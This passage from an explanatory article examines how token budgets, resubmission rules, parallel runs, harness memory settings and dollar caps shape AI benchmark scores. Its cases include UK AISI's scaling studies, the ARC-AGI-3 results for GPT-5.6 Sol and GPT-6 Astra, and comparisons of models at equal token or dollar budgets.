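| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | +10 points |

The researchers conclude that newer models improved mainly through reach and reliability, most clearly on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, the largest change was in token use, which fell by half.

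Newer models solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, so the researchers repeated the token comparison using only tasks that every model could solve. The newest models still used about 39% fewer tokens on TerminalBench, 37% fewer on HealthBench and 22% fewer on SWE-Bench Pro. Token use on Humanity's Last Exam again showed no clear change, and FrontierMath had too few problems that every model solved to make the comparison.

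Although these averages don't show it, UK AISI says that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. It has not yet published the details.

### How a small budget understates newer models

Suppose an older model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and gains 5 percentage points from each tenfold increase, while a newer one scores 35% and gains 15 points. The newer model leads by 5 points at 1 million tokens, 15 at 10 million and 25 at 100 million, so an evaluator who stops at 1 million would measure only a fifth of the lead at 100 million.

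The study found this pattern on some benchmarks. It measured the pattern with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every newer model beats every older one, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if age makes no difference.

| Benchmark | Release date and score at the cap | Release date and gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| FrontierMath | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.73 | 0.07 |
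| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| HealthBench | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Newer models' scores rose faster with token budget on TerminalBench and FrontierMath. On Humanity's Last Exam, newer models scored higher but gained at about the same rate as older ones, so a small budget would understate their lead much less than on the other two benchmarks. Six models give only 15 pairs to compare, and a τ of 0.60 means 12 of those pairs were in the expected order.

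Those pairs also mix two developers' effort scales. The Claude models ran at xhigh and the OpenAI models at high, and the conversion tables that UK AISI publishes for Inspect show that such labels are not equivalent across companies. The OpenAI models may have reasoned less per call than they could have. Comparing successive Claude models, or successive OpenAI models, avoids most of this problem.

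Task length is another reason. UK AISI finds that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, where a newer model would show its advantage. UK AISI has so far checked this relationship only for cybersecurity and software tasks, and the results vary a lot around the trend.

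The token budget can change how fast AI seems to be improving. UK AISI estimates each model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls below 80%. On the CTF tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the newest models from about 2 hours to about 14. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

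*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, objects to calling all of this inference scaling. Redwood argues that, over a certain range, an AI system uses more tokens on a longer task for the same reason a person uses more hours, and the AI's cost stays a constant fraction of the human cost. On this view, a budget that ends a 20-hour task early is like the output limits that were too small to fit a 13-disc Tower of Hanoi solution. The model scores low because it has too few tokens to do the work, and this is no evidence that it would do better on a short question by thinking longer.

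The objection changes how the curves should be interpreted, but it supports the advice to use large budgets. It is also a reason to interpret the two largest gains differently. Humanity's Last Exam questions are self-contained and the model answers them without tools, so the gain past 64,000 tokens came from trying again. FrontierMath problems involve writing and running code, and some may need more than a million tokens.

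### Submitting again, with and without feedback

Letting a model submit more than once raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The table gives the increase from the first submission to the best score reached, and the number of submissions needed to get 90% of that increase. For HealthBench, the researchers converted partial scores to pass or fail, using the median, 0.38, as the threshold.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions for 90% of the gain (without / with) |
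|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 3 / 3 |

HealthBench gained about 14 points on average from resubmission but almost nothing from tokens beyond 16,000, because its answers are short and the useful second and third submissions came early in the run. The study's curve already includes those submissions by the typical budget. A published HealthBench run accepts only one answer, so the gains beyond typical budgets leave out part of the new rules' effect.

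Feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, it more than doubled the gain. A model told that its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another, with up to 999 submissions allowed. The researchers had removed multiple-choice questions for this reason, but some short-answer questions may still have only a few plausible answers.

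Like pass@5, the result with feedback is realistic only for work that has a reliable checker. For expert questions like those in the exam, the 9.3-point gain is more relevant, but even that is too high, because a right answer anywhere in the list counts as correct.

Most runs never used up their budgets. Without feedback, the repetition check ended 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam and every run on HealthBench. Only TerminalBench runs often reached the cap, in 34% of cases without feedback. A run's score can't change after the run ends, so its curve is flat from that point. Where a curve levels off, the model may have had no new approaches left to try, or the repetition check by GPT-4o-mini may have ended runs too early. The curves for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench can't show what a different prompt or harness would have achieved with the remaining millions of tokens.

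### Scoring the first or last submission

Users normally receive one answer from a model. In a secondary analysis of the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues scored the first or the last submission instead of the best. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

The researchers report no fall in score on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept a correct solution once they had one. This can only apply to the last submission, since by their figures counting only the first would have lowered the score by 12.7 points. Someone using a model for software work can therefore let it revise its solution and take the final version. On HealthBench, taking the final version would lose some of the good answers.

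A model could also choose among the submissions. The researchers mention a small pilot in which a language model recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks, but they give no numbers. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can organise scattered information, reports little gain from combining runs without the answer key. Its researchers ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times on each task. Using the key to pick the best run raised the average score by 4.5 points. Without the key, a consensus method lowered the score by 0.2 points and a majority vote raised it by 0.5, and both used three times as many tokens as a single run.

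McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what extra compute can achieve, since they used one plain harness and no elaborate search. The method supports that description, but the scoring can overstate what extra compute achieves because it credits the best submission. The results are therefore probably a lower bound only for tasks with a reliable checker.

### One long run or ten short ones

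The researchers also tested whether it was better to spend a token budget on one long run or split it equally among ten. With 10 million tokens, for example, they compared one run of 10 million with ten runs of 1 million, counting the task as solved if any run succeeded. They pooled the runs with and without feedback. These are the average scores at each benchmark's cap, and the total budget at which ten runs overtook one.

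| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs overtake at |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Parallel scaling helped most on the two benchmarks without tools, where a new attempt uses few tokens. On the other three, each run needs many tokens before it makes progress, so splitting a small budget across ten runs makes each one too short.

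Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues give a reason for this in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. They find that successful runs on any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale. The model's chance of success is therefore low until its token use nears that number, then climbs quickly. With repeated independent attempts, even the first has some chance of success. The average over a whole benchmark still looks smooth, as it does for repeated attempts, because the tasks differ so much.

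The large gains on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam should be discounted somewhat, because a single run and ten runs get the same total token allowance but don't use the same amount of it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a single run usually ended when the model began to repeat itself, often with most of its 5 million tokens unused. Ten runs get ten fresh starts and can use far more of the allowance. Part of the 19-point advantage may come from this extra token use.

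HealthBench's grader, GPT-4o-mini, is another problem. When the researchers rescored a sample with two stronger models, its scores were typically off by about 0.24 on a scale of 0 to 1. They argue that this doesn't matter because the scores were too high about as often as too low, but such errors cancel out in an average, not when the best of several scores counts. Suppose all ten of a model's answers deserve 0.30, below the pass mark of 0.38. With errors of that size, each answer has a 37% chance of passing by luck, and if the errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one passes. The real errors tend to fall on the same questions, which reduces the effect, but grading noise probably still accounts for some of the 28-point gain.

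The grader was much more reliable on Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in the sample, far too few to explain the gain there.

Newer models gained less from parallel runs on every benchmark. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored lower with ten short runs than with one long one, although a single problem could account for the difference. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models make better use of a long run. Newer models also solve more tasks on the first try, so additional runs can add less.

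*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that on open-ended tasks, where solutions vary in quality instead of being right or wrong, agents improved quickly at first and then more slowly. People in past programming contests, by contrast, improved at an increasing rate. Eventually, a long agent run did worse than independent attempts with the same total number of tokens, so the best way to divide a budget depends on its size as well as on the model. It may make sense to let a run continue until its gains slow down and then start another.

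### What the researchers recommend

McFadyen and colleagues advise evaluators to publish scores over a range of budgets. The resulting curve shows whether a model had stopped improving when the test ended or its score is only a lower bound. Producing a curve need not take more computation than a single test at the largest budget. The researchers built each curve from one set of long runs by recording when each run first succeeded. This works as long as the model doesn't adjust its approach to a budget it has been shown, since a smaller budget would then change how it works from the start.

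They also want evaluators to state the rules that affected the score: how many answers a model could submit, what feedback it received, and whether the tokens went into one run or several. Evaluators should explain why those rules suit the purpose of the test. A study of what a well-funded attacker could do might allow large budgets and feedback, while a study of ordinary use should not assume the user has an answer key.

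The institute recommends tracking progress over time by comparing models under the same rules and over the same wide range of budgets. But large budgets are not always worth the money. On SWE-Bench Pro, the last 14 million tokens of each run's allowance raised the score by 0.3 points.

UK AISI is trying to determine a "minimum informative budget" for its tests, the point beyond which more compute doesn't let a model solve any new tasks, and to develop ways to predict high-budget scores from cheaper runs. It had argued for larger budgets a few months earlier in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, also treats a score as a function of what the evaluator spends. It notes that comparing an agent with a person requires a common unit, such as dollars, and expects the agent's gains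 from more spending to level off sooner than the person's on most current tasks.

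## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

UK AISI could not say how much compaction had contributed to its scores. OpenAI published a test in July 2026 that helps with this question. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same ARC-AGI-3 games at the same effort level in two harnesses, and the model scored nearly three times as high in the one that preserved more of its earlier work. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as the successor to its coloured-grid puzzles.

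### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* replaces single puzzles with small turn-based games. On each turn the model receives a frame, which is a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and replies with one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment to learn what each action does and how to win. Nothing in the game changes between turns, so taking longer to think doesn't put a model at a disadvantage.

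Each game has several levels, and a player must finish one to reach the next. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player that forgets those rules will struggle. ARC Prize made 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition.

As with ARC-AGI-2, the human score of 100% means only that at least two people finished each game. Ten people tried each game, and OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

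### A score for using few actions

ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline, roughly the median for people who finished that level.

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

| Model's actions compared with the human baseline | Level score |
|---|---|
| The same | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| 2 times as many | 25% |
| 3 times as many | 11% |
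| 5 times as many | 4% |

A model that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level. (The formula as printed in the paper squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%.) Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

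(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 47%

The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It argues that this hardly affects scores, since a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. That is true for the level itself, but a model stopped on level 3 never reaches levels 4 and 5, which carry 60% of the weight and which it might have played well.

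ARC-AGI-3 does not count reasoning as an action. A model gets the same score for a move whether it writes 50 tokens or 50,000 before making it, so the extra reasoning raises only the cost.

### What the harness discarded

ARC Prize's official harness gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. According to the prompt, the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn. OpenAI's models do not include their private reasoning in the reply.

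Scores were very low at first. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6 at max effort, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which attributes the failures to the models' reasoning. The models identified what an action did but inferred the wrong general rule from it, mistook the game for another one, or beat a level without learning how the game worked. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% at max effort.

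This puzzled OpenAI, because Sol had finished much longer commercial games such as Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames two features of the harness.

- After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.
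- When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

The second limit restricts the history to at most 42 frames, assuming one character for each of a frame's 4,096 cells. One public game has a level that takes people about 50 actions. A model that played that level as efficiently as a person would no longer have its first moves in the history by the time it finished.

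OpenAI then ran Sol with the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. The model kept its reasoning from turn to turn, and compaction summarised old history instead of deleting it. All runs in this table used max effort.

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| 55 semi-private games | 7.8% | not reported |

On the public games, the new settings also cut output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI says that Sol thought for less time before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and that it followed more coherent strategies. Sol ran at max effort in both harnesses, so the same effort level produced very different amounts of reasoning.

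OpenAI reported these figures for its own model, and it gives only the combined effect of the two settings. Still, a gain of 25 points is equivalent to about six more perfect games out of 25, which is hard to attribute to luck. The test doesn't show how much the same harness lowered GPT-5.5's score. Losing its reasoning after every move could explain why GPT-5.5 beat a level without learning the game, but OpenAI did not rerun the model to check.

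### The case for a common interface

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard setup without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. François Chollet, by contrast, accepted general API settings that any customer can use, but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

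ARC Prize had reason to be wary of custom harnesses. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Much of the skill evidently came from the people who designed the harness. ARC Prize lists results from such systems separately, on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores. One entry, Tycho, has a self-reported score of 100.0% on the public games at a cost of $2,986.

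That evidence doesn't count against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no information about the games. *ARC-AGI-3* itself predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would move behind the providers' APIs, as written-out reasoning did with o1. ARC Prize also argues on principle that a future AGI should cope with a new task without outside help. The main disagreement is over whether a model's access to its own earlier reasoning counts as outside help.

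Testing every model through the same interface can also handicap some more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. A model that does more of its reasoning in its visible replies would lose less when the harness discards private reasoning. The Decoder also reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI connection that lacked features already available for Claude.

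The common interface changed during the year. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. It did not retest the six models it had already run, because that would have cost about $40,000. Part of the rise from the launch scores may therefore come from the prompt.

The Decoder's headline comparison is between Sol's 38.3% and the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier, but Sol's score is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones. With the new settings, Sol's semi-private score would be about 22%, behind Opus 5, if it rose by the same factor as its public score, or about 33%, ahead of Opus 5, if it rose by the same number of points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize now says in its testing policy that they are harder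 and that it expects semi-private scores to be higher. Sol scored higher on the public games in the official harness, which fits the paper's description.

### Astra at six effort levels

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The scores and total costs below are for the 55 semi-private games and come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

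| Effort level | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, raising the effort level from low to max added 45.2 points to the score and cut the cost by about a third. The max run had both the highest score and the lowest cost.

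In the Provider Adapter harness, the scores at all six effort levels are within 3.2 points of each other. The widely quoted 99.9% is the highest of the six. One game is worth 1.8 points, so a single run per effort level can't show which level is best in this harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the run at max effort, while the published version gave 99.99%.

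The harness affected scores more than the effort level did. TNW points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with effort set to none in the Provider Adapter harness than with effort set to max in the Standard one. The six Provider Adapter runs cost $118,000 in total, about half the $240,000 for the Standard runs.

ARC Prize did not test why effort mattered so much more in the Standard harness. One likely reason is that this harness discards the model's private reasoning after each turn, so the model must reconstruct the game from the frames and its notes. More effort gives it a better chance of reconstructing the game correctly and writing useful notes. Astra's notes were compact and precise. One recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. ARC Prize does not say whether the notes were better at higher effort. When the harness keeps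 the reasoning, a little thinking on each turn can accumulate over a whole game, so the amount per turn may matter less.

Effort may also seem unimportant in the Provider Adapter harness because Astra scored 97% or more at every effort level, which left little room for improvement. Harder games might reveal a difference.

In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort, and ARC Prize does not explain why. With reasoning turned off, the model may have worked through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas at low effort it would have done that work in private reasoning, which is lost.

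The meaning of "none" in these runs is also unclear. According to UK AISI's documentation, Astra rejects that setting with an error. If ARC Prize left the setting blank, OpenAI's default of medium would have applied, which is consistent with the similar none and medium rows in the Standard harness. But in the Provider Adapter harness, none cost 22% more than medium, which fits the trend of costs rising at lower effort levels and suggests that the setting had some effect.

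### How more reasoning can cost less

On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 cost more at each higher effort level. Each attempt at a puzzle needs only one response, so longer reasoning costs more. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes many turns, and the customer pays for the history again on each turn.

cost of a game = number of turns × (history cost per turn + output cost per turn)

If a model reasons more and takes fewer turns, the second factor rises but the first falls. The following example uses Astra's prices of $1 per million cached input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but the numbers of turns and tokens are invented. Each turn resends 100,000 tokens of history.

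| | Little reasoning per turn | More reasoning per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 400 | 100 |
| Output tokens per turn | 500 | 4,000 |
| History cost per turn | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Output cost per turn | $0.025 | $0.20 |
| Cost of the game | $50 | $30 |

The model that uses more reasoning produces twice as many output tokens over the whole game but costs 40% less. Without caching, the history would cost ten times as much, so the saving would be larger.

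This would explain why costs fell as effort rose in the Provider Adapter harness, but ARC Prize did not test it. It gives action counts only for the max run in that harness, in which Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The scores don't show the other runs' action counts, because a model gets 100% whether it matches the human baseline on every level or uses half as many actions. The none run could therefore have used about twice as many actions as the max run and still scored almost the same.

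In the Standard harness, a model that fails early in a game can cost less to run because it plays fewer levels and takes fewer turns. For example, a model that gets stuck on level 2 stops after five times the human number of actions and never reaches the later levels. This might be why the low run, which had the worst score, cost less than the medium run.

ARC Prize compared the harnesses on 167 combinations of game and effort level, from the public and semi-private sets, in which both succeeded. On these, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster than the Standard runs. If ARC Prize ran all 80 games at all six effort levels, there were 480 combinations, so this comparison excluded roughly two-thirds of them. Those were mostly games that Astra failed in the Standard harness.

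### What each harness is for

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different providers under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. Its results are closer to what a customer would get by building a product on Astra with OpenAI's recommended settings. But if every provider has its own adapter, a ranking based on those scores reflects differences in memory features as well as models. ARC Prize now reports both results with separate labels.

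Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, though many reports compare them directly, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too. In the Standard harness at max effort, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a gain of 55 points. Sol has no published score on the semi-private games in the Provider Adapter harness, so the improvement under those conditions is unknown.

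Astra also seems to have used fewer tokens than Sol. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that Sol's official run cost close to $20,000, and TNW reports that Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Sol's. If Sol's price had not changed since July, Astra's $26,098 run would have cost about $10,400 at Sol's rates, roughly half the cost of Sol's run.

Claude Opus 5 is harder to compare because ARC Prize had time to test it only at high effort. It scored 30.2%, well below Astra's 54.8% at high effort in the Standard harness but above Astra's 17.5% at low. Opus 5 might have scored higher at max effort, or in a harness that used more of Anthropic's features. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, but that is not an official result.

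Training may also explain part of the difference between older and newer models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the game format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. There is no proof that Anthropic targeted the benchmark. Comparing Astra with itself in two harnesses avoids this problem.

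ARC Prize treats Astra's result as a major advance but does not claim the model is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work.

### Runs above the stated limit

All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows, and the cheapest cost $17,332. The same limit had kept o3-preview's 1,024-sample result off an earlier leaderboard. ARC Prize also states in its leaderboard notes that the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. It does not explain the exception for Astra.

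Claude Opus 4.8 and then Sol exceeded the cost limit before Astra did, and Sol's run cost about twice the limit. After testing Opus 4.8, ARC Prize said it would introduce a maximum cost per game. If one applied to Astra, it must have been at least $905, the average cost per game of its run at "none" reasoning effort in the Standard harness.

Enforcing the $10,000 limit would probably change the scores. Spread evenly over 55 games, it allows about $182 per game. Astra averaged $475 per game at max effort in the Standard harness and $315 in the Provider Adapter harness. Many games would therefore stop before the later levels, which count the most. For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

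## Comparing models at equal token or dollar budgets

An evaluator can try to make two models' scores comparable by giving both the same budget. The result still depends on the budget's size and whether it is set in tokens, dollars or minutes, because models differ in how much they write, what they cost and how fast they run.

### Four open models at seven output limits

*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models at output limits of 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The models were Meta's LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, where "B" stands for billions of parameters. The paper used the GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond benchmarks and counted answers cut off by the limit as wrong.

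| Benchmark | Output limit | Leader | Second | Significant lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | Yes |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 76.6% | No |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 67.1% | No |
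| GPQA Diamond | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% | Weakly |
| GPQA Diamond | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% | No |

The last column uses McNemar's test, which is based only on the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. It shows whether those questions are split between the models more unevenly than chance would explain.

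On GSM8K, LLaMA-3.3 70B leads GPT-OSS 20B by 14 points at 256 tokens but trails it by 17 at 4,096. The researchers claim significant reversals on all three benchmarks (p < 0.01), but their table supports this only for GSM8K. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B's lead at 4,096 tokens could be due to chance (p = 0.11). On GPQA Diamond, LLaMA-3 8B's lead at 512 tokens has a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence when there are a dozen comparisons. That model's score of 21.2% is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

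Guedes de Souza and Panisson ran every model at temperature zero and did not mention the token limit in their prompts. Raising the limit should therefore only let a model write more of the same response before it is cut off. The GSM8K reversal shows that GPT-OSS 20B needs more tokens to finish its solutions but gets more of them right when it finishes.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found 1,193 cases in which a model answered correctly at a smaller token limit and wrongly at a larger one, despite finishing both responses. Variation between runs is a likelier cause than overthinking, which is what they call these cases. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens shouldn't have affected a model that finished its answer within 512, and at temperature zero it should have written the same answer again. LLaMA-3 8B accounts for 712 of the cases, and the researchers ran it on three companies' servers,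 which may not produce identical output. Differences between companies' servers can't be the only reason, because LLaMA-3.3 70B ran on one company's servers and still accounts for 297.

The counts also overstate how many questions were affected, because they include a question once for each pair of token limits that shows the effect. The researchers describe them as counts of separate questions. A question that a model got right at 512 tokens and wrong at the three larger limits would count three times.

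On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B comes first if cut-off answers count as wrong. When the researchers kept only the questions that all four models had finished, Qwen-3 32B came first with 86.7%. Qwen-3 32B writes the longest responses, so its unfinished answers probably caused most of the exclusions. This may have favoured it by leaving questions that are easy for it. GPT-OSS 20B is the better choice for a user limited to 4,096 tokens, but the test can't show which model is better with no limit.

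Even the largest limit, 4,096 tokens, is small for a reasoning model, since OpenAI advises developers to reserve 25,000. At that limit, Qwen-3 32B still ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3 70B. Guedes de Souza and Panisson left out o1 and DeepSeek-R1 because they were unsure whether the limit would restrict those models' internal reasoning. Their results show that rankings can change with the limit, but not which current model would score highest at a realistic one.

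### Dollar caps on accounting tasks

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) sets budgets in dollars instead. The benchmark has 160 bookkeeping tasks at ten invented companies. In a typical task, the model must find and read seven or eight files, reconcile two sets of accounts and report the differences. Experts wrote about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task. The score is the average share of criteria a model meets over three runs.

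The researchers tested five models with caps of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. They enforced each cap as a total token budget, calculated by assuming that 90% of the tokens are input and 10% are output:

tokens = dollars / (0.9 × input price + 0.1 × output price)

Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If 90% of the tokens are input, the average price is $14 per million, so a dollar buys about 71,400 tokens. With Muse Spark 1.1, a cheaper model from Meta, a dollar buys about 645,000.

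| Model | Tokens for $1 | Gain from $1 to $50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71,420 | +43.4 points | 39.1 to 47.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74,070 | +12.3 | 9.2 to 15.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 185,180 | +9.1 | 6.5 to 11.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 645,160 | +4.7 | 2.3 to 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 208,330 | +2.8 | −0.2 to 5.9 |

Fable 5 gained by far the most, partly because it could do so little for a dollar. With a $1 cap, it scored zero on 38.8% of the tasks, probably because many tasks need more than 71,000 tokens just to read the files and write an answer. Price explains only part of the gain, since GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same number of tokens and gained less than a third as much.

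The harness showed the models how many tokens they had left at every step, and gave them one more turn to submit an answer when they ran out. They could therefore plan for a small budget, unlike the models in the output-limit study. Showing models a budget may even improve their scores, since Fable 5, Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored slightly higher with a limit of 5 million tokens than with no limit. Benchek and colleagues suggest that models without a limit kept exploring after they had found their best answer.

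The ranking of Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 reverses as the spending cap rises. Their scores at $5 and $10 below are their $1 scores plus the reported gains.

| Cap per task | Fable 5: tokens | Fable 5: score | Muse Spark 1.1: tokens | Muse Spark 1.1: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 71,420 | 11.8% | 645,160 | 47.2% |
| $5 | 357,140 | 42.2% | 3,225,800 | 51.3% |
| $10 | 714,280 | 48.5% | 6,451,610 | 51.8% |
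| $50 | 3,571,420 | 55.2% | 32,258,060 | 51.9% |

With a budget of $5 each, Muse Spark 1.1 leads Fable 5 by 9 points. When the two models use roughly equal numbers of tokens (3.6 million for Fable 5 and 3.2 million for Muse Spark 1.1), Fable 5 leads by 4 points but has ten times the dollar budget. With a $50 cap for both, Fable 5 leads by 3 points but costs about six times as much, averaging $32.36 per run compared with $5.25 for Muse Spark 1.1.

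### When a cheaper model overtakes

A model that scores lower than another at equal tokens can score higher at equal dollars if its tokens are cheap enough. Suppose two models each gain 10 points from every tenfold increase in tokens. Model A scores 60% with a million tokens and costs $10 per million. Model B scores 55% with a million tokens and costs $2 per million. For $10, Model B can use five million tokens, which raises its score to about 62%, compared with Model A's 60%.

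1. At a million tokens each, A leads by 5 points.
2. At $10 each, A still gets a million tokens, but B gets 5 million.
3. The extra tokens raise B's score by 10 × log₁₀(5), or 7 points, to 62%.
4. B now leads by 2 points.

In general, B overtakes A if

points gained per tenfold increase × log₁₀(price ratio) > A's lead at equal tokens

If both models gained only 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens, B would reach 58.5% and A would still score higher. A low price helps most on tests where extra tokens raise the score. By a budget of $10, Muse Spark 1.1's score has stopped rising, so its low price no longer helps and Fable 5 can catch up.

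### What each kind of budget holds fixed

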